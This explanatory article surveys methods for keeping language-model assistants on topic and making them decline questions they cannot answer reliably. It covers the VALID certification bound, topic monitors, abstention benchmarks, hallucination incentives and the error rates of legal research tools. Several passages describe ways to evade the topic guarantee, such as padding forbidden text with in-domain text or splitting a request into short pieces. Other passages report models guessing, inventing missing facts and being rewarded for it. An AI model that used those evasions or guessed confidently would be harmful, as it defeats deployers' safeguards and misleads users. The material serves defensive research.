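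All of these gates check a request before the model answers, but an answer can go off topic partway through. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) presents a monitor that labels the topic of each token as the model writes it. The monitor was trained on synthetic conversations about seven business topics, including customer service, law and healthcare. Inserting off-topic asides, removing topics or reordering sections lowered its score by at most 5 points out of 100.

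A company could use this monitor to stop a billing assistant that starts giving legal advice. But the monitor has no label for text outside its seven topics, a limitation it shares with the plain intent classifiers that CLINC150's designers wanted to improve on. If the assistant began explaining how to roast a chicken, the monitor would label the explanation as one of the seven topics.

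## A mathematical limit on off-topic answers: the VALID method

The gates and monitors described so far have been tested only on requests that somebody thought to include, so a request disguised in a new way may still get through. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to prove a limit on off-topic answers that holds for every prompt a user could type, including attacks not yet invented. They call such a guarantee domain certification and their method VALID.

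A model has a certificate at level ε for one particular answer if no prompt can make the probability of that answer exceed ε. It has a domain certificate if this is true of every answer in a forbidden set, F.

F doesn't have to contain everything off-topic. To decide what to include, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the answer and whether it could do harm. For a health chatbot, instructions for tax fraud clearly belong in F. A love poem might too, because free poetry uses up the company's computing budget. "The sky is blue" repeated three times can be left out, and so can gibberish like Mini-Enedina's.

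### Why one probability is not enough

A simple way to recognise off-topic text is to train a model on the domain and reject any text to which the model assigns a low probability, but this can fail badly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on newsgroup posts and tested whether its probabilities could separate them from sentences in film reviews. They measured the chance that the method would rate a random film-review sentence as more suspicious than a random newsgroup post. Guessing would score 0.5, but the method scored 0.008, so it almost always rated the newsgroup post as more suspicious.

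Length is probably the main reason. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a short sentence about a film can easily be more probable than a long post on the right subject. With full-length film reviews, the score rose to 0.755. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) had found a similar problem in bacterial DNA, where background statistics heavily affected the score.

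The remedy is to divide by a second model's probability for the same text. A general model and a domain model both assign low probabilities to long texts, so the effect of length largely cancels out, and the ratio measures how much better one model predicts the text than the other. With this likelihood ratio, the score on the film-review sentences rose from 0.008 to 1.000. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the ratio is the best possible test when both distributions are known exactly, but language models only approximate them.

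Short questions contain little text from which to compute the ratio, so the same researchers also scored the answers, as VALID does. For example, MetaMath, a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. It calculated that 30 states are 60% of 50 and answered "30". The answer is plainly odd, even though the question could have come from anywhere.

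### How VALID works

VALID combines a general model, L, with a much smaller guide model, G, which its developers train from scratch on text from the domain.

1. L writes an answer y to the user's prompt x. The software records L(y|x), the probability that L gave to that exact answer.
2. G scores the answer without the prompt, which gives G(y).
3. The software releases the answer if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most kN, where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a setting that the developer chooses.
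4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed tries, the system returns the word "Abstained".

Despite that word, this is a refusal, because the test concerns the domain, not whether L could answer correctly. The allowance grows with N because each token adds to the gap between the two models. Emde and colleagues adapted the rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which limits how much any one copyrighted work can influence a model's output.

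The combined system, M, then obeys the following limit for every prompt x:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

On any one try, L produces y with probability L(y|x). If that probability is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the software rejects y, so the chance of releasing it on that try is zero. Otherwise, the chance is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T tries, the chance of releasing y is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). G never receives the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit.

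An attacker who makes L more likely to write a forbidden answer also makes the software more likely to reject it. Suppose the forbidden answer is "The cow drinks milk". The prompt "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk" makes L very likely to write it, but that also makes the ratio large, so the software rejects the answer. With a vaguer prompt, such as "Which animal drinks milk?", the software may accept the sentence, but only because L was unlikely to write it.

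Other recent guarantees for filters are weaker in this respect. Li and colleagues' guarantee for their SCOPE gate limits false refusals, not off-topic answers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that a filter misses, but its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter or requests unlike those used to set the filter.

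### A worked example

This example uses two 20-token answers, with k = 2 and T = 1. L gives each token in both answers a probability of 0.1. Emde and colleagues use these per-token probabilities to illustrate the method.

| | In-domain answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| G's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of L to G, per token | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Decision when k = 2 | Release | Reject |
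| Probability of the whole answer under L | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Limit for any prompt | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |

The limit for the off-topic answer is 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, which is about 90 million times lower than the answer's probability under L. This comparison understates the protection, because a "repeat after me" prompt could push the probability under L close to 1 without changing the limit. The limit for the in-domain answer is higher than its probability under L, so it doesn't restrict that answer.

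A higher k rejects fewer in-domain answers but weakens the limit on off-topic ones. Raising k from 2 to 3 would make the limit 2²⁰, or about a million, times weaker. Lowering it to 0.9 would tighten the limit but also reject the in-domain answer. Allowing ten tries, by comparison, weakens the limit only tenfold. In the medical experiment described next, allowing five tries roughly halved false refusals when k was above 2.

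### The medical experiment

For their main test, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as L. They trained G, which had 184 million parameters, on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research papers. They then trained it on L's own answers to PubMedQA questions to adapt it to L's style. The off-topic answers came from the non-medical categories of SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions about Wikipedia articles.

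As a plain detector, the ratio rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones at the best threshold. A strong guarantee needs a stricter threshold, though, and at a bound of 10⁻⁵ the system rejected 15% of medical answers.

The researchers also measured how much the guarantee reduces accuracy. Llama 3 scored 73.4% on PubMedQA without restrictions, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted only if L picked the right option from yes, no and maybe, and VALID would also release the written answer supplied with the benchmark. The scores therefore don't measure whether L's own written answers were correct.

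The results also don't show whether VALID removed any errors. At the tighter bound, it kept about 65% of L's correct answers. If it rejected wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, about 27% of the released answers would still be wrong, the same share as without VALID. If the rejected answers were mostly wrong, the released answers could be more accurate despite the lower score, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers were rejected.

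Results were much weaker on medical questions from MMLU, the exam collection that OffTopicEval also used. The score was 14.1% at a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% at a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1. With a looser threshold the system reached 65%, so VALID had rejected many of L's correct answers. Although the questions were medical, many of their answers didn't resemble those G was trained on. Emde and colleagues expect that training G on such questions would help.

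### One answer at a time

VALID limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. A company would usually rather know the chance that its assistant gives any forbidden answer. That chance can be far higher than the chance of any single answer, because the same advice can be worded in a huge number of ways.

Emde and colleagues give the example of a company that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough if only one possible response is forbidden. If a million were, each with a probability at the bound, the guarantee would allow a forbidden response to one request in a thousand, or about 315,000 a year.

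In principle, the limits can be added up. For all forbidden answers of length N, the sum is

2^(kN) · T · (total probability that G gives to those answers)

With k = 2, T = 1 and 20 tokens, the sum is below 1 only if G would write a forbidden answer of that length less than once in about a trillion attempts. Nobody can list all the forbidden answers to check this, and Emde and colleagues call the calculation intractable.

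A hypothetical attack shows why the total matters. Suppose a prompt makes L follow the 20 off-topic tokens from the worked example with 27 tokens of ordinary medical text. If the per-token figures stay the same, the average ratio falls from 3.3 bits to just under 2, and the software releases the whole answer. The guarantee still holds, because any one 47-token answer is extremely improbable. But L could add any of countless pieces of medical text, and any of them would serve the attacker's purpose. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which L copies a string that G scores highly. They think it would be difficult because the attacker can't see G's scores, only whether the system released the answer.

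Splitting a request into parts could also help an attacker. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that the copyright guarantee behind VALID's rule gives no protection against a series of prompts. VALID's limits are weak for short answers, so a user might get forbidden advice a few words at a time. With the figures in the worked example, the limit is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for three off-topic tokens, compared with 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ for 20. In the medical experiment, the researchers concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens because shorter ones are often ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could be about a disease or tourism.

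A different method does limit the total. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe. The software draws an answer from one model at random and looks up the probability that each model gives it. It then releases the answer with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

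Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An unsafe model gives an answer a probability of 0.3, and the other two give it 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the software draws that answer, it releases it about 0.15% of the time. After R rounds without a release, the software returns nothing. For any set of unsafe answers, the chance of releasing one is at most R times the average chance that the s safest models would produce one.

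However, this limit depends on how the models respond to the prompt, so a jailbreak that works on all of them raises it. No prompt can raise VALID's limit. The method also returns few answers unless the safe models often assign similar probabilities to the same text, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may not. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as neither robust nor practical enough to deploy, and proposes a version that identifies unsafe models from the answers it rejects.

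### A second test and better guides

Nobody can list every answer in F, so researchers calculate VALID's bound on a sample of off-topic answers and take the highest limit they find. A different sample can give a very different result. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) retested the published medical guide on off-topic data that included real ChatGPT conversations and answers written by a Llama model as well as SQuAD. They also tested new guides made by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones.

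| Guide | PubMedQA score at 10⁻⁵ | PubMedQA score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, second test | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained, taught to find off-topic text improbable | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained, turned into a yes-or-no classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

In the second test, L scored 72.5% without restrictions, so the change in VALID's results has little to do with L. The wider sample is the most likely cause. Because the bound is a maximum, a single off-topic answer to which G assigns a high probability can force a much stricter threshold for every answer. A medical answer left in the off-topic data would have the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have remained.

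The original guide did no better on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. For any bound below 1, it rejected more than half of valid medical answers. It was still a good detector: it scored a random off-topic answer as more suspicious than a random medical one 97% of the time. A company could therefore find VALID useful as a filter even where its guarantee has no practical value.

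Questions just outside the domain were harder to catch, as they were for other filters. Zhang, Qian and colleagues wrote 100 mathematics problems as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. At its best threshold, the original guide caught 86% of them and wrongly rejected 17% of medical answers. The classifier made no mistakes on this test. It is debatable whether a dosage calculation is off-topic for a medical assistant, since a hospital might well want it answered.

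The classifier's results are impressive, but using a classifier changes what the bound means. The proof works for any positive score, so G doesn't have to be a language model. Training raises a classifier's score for medical answers and lowers it for others, but the score doesn't have to reflect how often anyone would write the text. This may be why the classifier performs no worse at 10⁻¹⁰ than at 10⁻⁵. With the other pretrained guide in the table, the limit on a typical off-topic answer was thousands of orders of magnitude below its probability under L. A gap that large mostly reflects how far training lowered the scores. If the classifier mistakes a forbidden answer for a medical one, the limit for that answer may be above 1 and give no protection.

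Unlike VALID's original guide, both new guides also need examples of what to reject. In IBM's experiments, fine-tuned models often failed to reject kinds of requests that were missing from their training data. The classifier did well on two conversation datasets it had not trained on, but these were general chats much like some of its training examples.

### Right for taxes, wrong for showers

G scores an answer without the question, which makes the guarantee independent of the prompt but can also let off-topic answers through. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, so G should score it as plausible. If someone asks how often to shower, the same answer is off-topic and terrible advice, but the system may still release it. The researchers suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer,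 since G would probably reject a sentence about showers. The pretrained guides have the same weakness.

G can also assign a false statement about the right subject as high a probability as a true one. A sentence that recommends a drug and one that warns against it may differ by a single word. Emde and colleagues therefore expect that VALID can keep a model on its subject but can't ensure that its answers are true.

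Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and having Llama 3 8B write convincing explanations for the false versions. The original guide rated a random false explanation as more suspicious than a random true answer 80% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B, used as a guide without medical fine-tuning, did so 84% of the time, and the classifier 92%. These scores are better than guessing, but they may reflect little medical knowledge. If the true answers came from PubMedQA's research papers, a guide could have told the two groups apart by their style. A hospital's assistant would write its right and wrong answers in the same style, so the guide would have much less evidence for telling them apart.

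## Declining to answer unfamiliar questions within the permitted topic

Topic filters, and even VALID's guarantee, let through on-topic questions that an assistant will get wrong, such as the pharmacy customer's question about a newly licensed drug. To fail gracefully here, the system has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and withhold the answer when that estimate is low.

### Answering only above a threshold

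In selective prediction, a system produces an answer with a confidence score, c, and releases the answer only if c is at least some threshold, γ. An expert system's certainty factors could serve as the score. For a language model, the simplest choice is the probability it assigns to its own answer.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate among the questions the system still answers. A risk–coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage, with one point for each threshold, and shows how much accuracy a developer can gain by having the system decline questions.

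In an invented example, the pharmacy assistant answers ten questions on each of two days. On both days, its scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.51 and 0.40, and it gets seven answers right. On the first day, which is an ordinary one, the wrong answers score 0.70, 0.51 and 0.40. On the second day, three customers ask about new drugs, which the assistant mistakes for older drugs with similar names, and the wrong answers score 0.97, 0.92 and 0.70.

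| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong, ordinary day | Wrong, new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| 0.60 | 8 | 1 (13%) | 3 (38%) |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 (0%) | 2 (33%) |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 (0%) | 2 (67%) |

On the ordinary day, a threshold of 0.75 removes all three errors and one right answer. On the other day, raising the threshold removes mostly right answers, and the answers with the highest confidence are the least reliable.

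Only the order of the scores affects the curve. If the assistant were overconfident by the same amount on every question, the developer could set a higher threshold. The method fails when the assistant is more overconfident about some questions than others.

### BERT and questions from elsewhere

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed that this happens with real data. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD to answer questions by picking out a few words from a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, using each collection in turn. These included questions about news stories, trivia questions with web snippets, and questions that took several steps to answer.

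BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% in four of the five other collections, and 18% in the fifth, so a filter that rejected everything unfamiliar would have discarded many correct answers. But BERT's probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to keep. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no single threshold suited both.

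The remedy was a calibrator, a small separate program that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses seven numbers, which are the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The researchers trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other collections, then tested it with a different collection to represent questions a developer had not foreseen. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings.

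| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after training BERT on the extra questions too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible score | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the limit set by BERT's accuracy. BERT got about 60% of the mixture right, so even if a confidence score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, BERT could answer only 75% of the questions (0.60/0.80) at 80% accuracy. The calibrator closed roughly 30% of the gap between the share answered using BERT's own probability and that limit, and less than 20% of the corresponding gap at 90% accuracy.

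The calibrator did better when the extra questions resembled the unforeseen ones. The two collections built on web snippets helped each other most, and no collection helped much with questions that took several steps to answer. When the researchers tested BERT on only familiar or only unfamiliar questions, the calibrator had almost no advantage, so the trouble came from mixing the two.

The strict scoring probably makes BERT look worse than it was. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the most confident answers marked wrong and found that 62 were acceptable answers in slightly different words.

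### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

A question can also be unanswerable no matter how much the system knows. Kamath and colleagues found that a confidence threshold barely helped detect such questions, scoring 53–54% on a version of SQuAD that included them, compared with 49% for the simplest baseline. An assistant that can tell when it is guessing may still fail to notice that a customer has left out essential information.

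*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. In the opening example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems.

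A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or answered only in part. A small language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched the human labels on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions without known answers, but almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost equally well. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that were more accurate on the rest of the dataset tended to abstain less.

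Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they were also worse at abstaining in mathematics and science, the fields such training concentrates on. When s1.1 could reason at greater length, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

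The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and in some cases the model made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, another study from 2025, likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. If so, a way to use that signal may be enough to improve abstention without giving models more knowledge.

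A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubted that a prompt could fix the underlying weakness. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess in two steps, starting with pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from repeated examples. The researchers prove, in a simplified setting, that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A narrow field may contain many facts that follow no pattern, such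 as one hospital's dosing rules.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, which beats 0 however small p is. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess then earns

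p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The same arithmetic produced the 60% threshold in the reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from its figures.

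| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, with two more right answers per 100 questions than the newer model, but it also gave 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the newer model scores higher when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered.

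The team's later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The error rates here are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
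|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, but a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it for every model in the table. The check works because guesses tend to vary, so it would not catch an assistant that mistakes a new drug for an old one every time.

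Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust. Without the check, however, all four models scored below zero when the instructions set a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this. *AbstentionBench* offers some evidence of a link between such rewards and guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 family of models through successive training stages, and abstention fell at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

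In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This may well be true of a general chatbot, whose maker has to please millions of people with different needs. The objection is weaker for a hospital, where a wrong dose is far worse than a call to the pharmacist. A deployer with one task and known users can also estimate L, which the maker of a general model can't do for everyone.

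### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores 0. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

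Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. The table compares it with two models from earlier snapshots of *AA-Omniscience*. The percentage of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all answers that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
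| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the gain from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is, if anything, understated. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from greater knowledge, since the share of questions left unanswered hardly changed. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer.

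Other current models decline to answer much more often. Artificial Analysis reports 4% in the last column of the table for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so both answer fewer than 4% of all questions incorrectly. However, neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64. This implies that they get at most about 65% of questions right and leave at least a third unanswered.

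Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Suppose one of the Gemini models gets 60% right (an invented figure), and so about 1.6% wrong. It scores higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. The developer of a quiz app would probably choose Fable, while a poison control centre might choose the Gemini model.

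Like any error rate, the 4% figure means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answered. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest error rate on the older question set, at 1%.

### A true passage about the wrong year

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall from memory. Many specialist assistants use retrieval instead, and they also have to recognise when a retrieved document doesn't apply. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions that included "insufficient information" as an option. For example, a model might be asked for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 and given a passage that correctly states the wage for 2016. Both the question and the passage are on topic, so a topic filter should let both through.

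The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and no reasoning, and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without help. When the inapplicable passage was added, the models kept the right answer 57% of the time, switched to the passage's answer 29% of the time and abstained 12% of the time. OLMo-2 switched on 73% of these questions, while the other five models switched on 16% to 26%.

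When asked directly in a separate test, the models recognised only 62% of the time that such a passage didn't apply, although every passage stated its own year, place or subject. Even when a model judged correctly, it took the wrong answer from the passage in 20% of cases.

Adding a passage with the right answer reduced switches to 0.9%, but it worked less well against a passage with a false statement about the right year. The models still followed the false passage 38% of the time when it came first and 4% when it came second. Retrieval software that puts its best match first could therefore do harm if that match is wrong.

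Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only passages that applied, not to correct them from memory, and to abstain if nothing suitable was available. With only the inapplicable passage, the results per 100 questions were:

| | Right | Misled | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 57 | 29 | 12 |
| With the instruction | 7 | 15 | 78 |

The instruction prevented 14 errors but also 50 right answers. That is a fair result for a legal tool that must base every answer on a document, since those right answers had come from the models' memory. But the models were still misled 15% of the time, and the instruction lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% when the models were given only the correct passage. Larger models or reasoning models may do better, but the study didn't include any.

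### Does a narrower topic improve abstention?

None of the studies described here uses a controlled comparison to test whether restricting a model's topic affects how well it declines unfamiliar questions within that topic. *OffTopicEval* varied the restriction but didn't score the answers to in-scope questions, and *AbstentionBench* scored abstention without restricting the topic. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they give one model the same medical questions, some of them about drugs it can't know about, with and without an instruction to discuss only medicine. They could then compare the error rates when the model answers the same share of questions in both conditions.

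The instruction alone probably helps little, because telling a model to discuss only medicine gives it no information about which of its medical answers are right. The system prompt that worked in *AbstentionBench* described when to abstain, and a developer could add it to a general assistant as easily. Specialist training can even do harm. As an earlier section showed, fine-tuning on new facts can make a model stop admitting when it doesn't know an answer, and reasoning training weakened abstention even in the subjects it focused on.

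The best argument for restricting the topic comes from the 2020 experiment, where BERT's own probabilities worked about as well as the calibrator on questions from a single source. If a restriction made the incoming questions more alike, one threshold might suit them all. But questions on the same topic can still differ in how familiar they are to the model. The pharmacy assistant gets questions about both old and new drugs, and BERT's probabilities worked poorly on that kind of mixture.

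OpenAI argues that a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether its answer is likely to be right. Declining may therefore be easy for a specialist assistant on subjects it never learned, but harder on its own subject, where it will usually know something.

Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a narrow scope does prevent hallucination. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else. Its permitted scope would be a list, like XCON's catalogue of parts, so the program could check any question against it. A pharmacy could build such a list for its opening hours, but not for everything a customer might ask about medicines.

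## Legal research tools and their error rates

Lawyers ask too wide a variety of questions for a program that answers only from a fixed list, but publishers have already collected and indexed the cases and statutes that settle many of them. Since 2023, the two largest of these publishers in the United States, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), have sold assistants that retrieve documents from their collections, write an answer and cite their sources. The users are lawyers with legal questions, so a topic filter would remove little, and almost every error the assistants make counts towards e_in, the in-scope error rate used earlier.

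LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, promised graceful failure. Its assistant was to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested claims like these in *Hallucination-Free?*.

### From a question to a cited answer

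A typical tool works in four steps:

1. It converts the lawyer's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches the collection for documents with similar numbers.
2. It gives the best matches, or excerpts from them, to a language model along with the question.
3. The model writes an answer based on these documents and cites them.
4. The software may check the citations against a citator, a database that records whether later courts have overruled a case.

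Legal research tools can fail at the first step by retrieving the wrong documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. The software would have had to do some legal reasoning before it could search well.

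A document can also be on the right subject but not apply, because it comes from another jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it. Finally, the model can misread a document that does apply. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' rights to the content they created in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

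The researchers compared each wrong answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and estimated how often each cause contributed. An error can have more than one cause.

| Share of errors involving ... | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
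| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw made 66 errors in the test and Lexis made 34. They had similar numbers of retrieval failures, about 13 for Westlaw and 16 for Lexis, but faulty reasoning contributed to about 40 of Westlaw's errors and about 10 of Lexis's. Most of the gap between them therefore seems to come from how they used the documents they found.

### The test and its results

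The researchers assembled 202 questions, taking 40 from existing question sets and writing or adapting the other 162. They registered the questions publicly before the main test so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy depended on a particular court or on recent changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had false premises. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

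Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to the three products and to GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had no documents to search. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply or left out citations for its main points. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly supported. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, and a second grader who checked 48 of them agreed 85% of the time. The table is calculated from the published counts.

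| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis and Practical Law each made 34 errors, 61% fewer than GPT-4. Lexis was better at answering, with 131 accurate answers compared with GPT-4's 98. Practical Law gave only 40 accurate answers. It made fewer errors than GPT-4 mainly because it gave fewer complete answers, and those were wrong about as often as GPT-4's. The incomplete column includes uncited answers, so it is an upper limit on how many questions each tool declined.

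### A real case that supports the wrong rule

In a trial run, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the standard courts apply in abortion cases. It gave the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Casey*, which it overruled in 2022. The correct answer was rational basis review, a much easier test for a state to pass.

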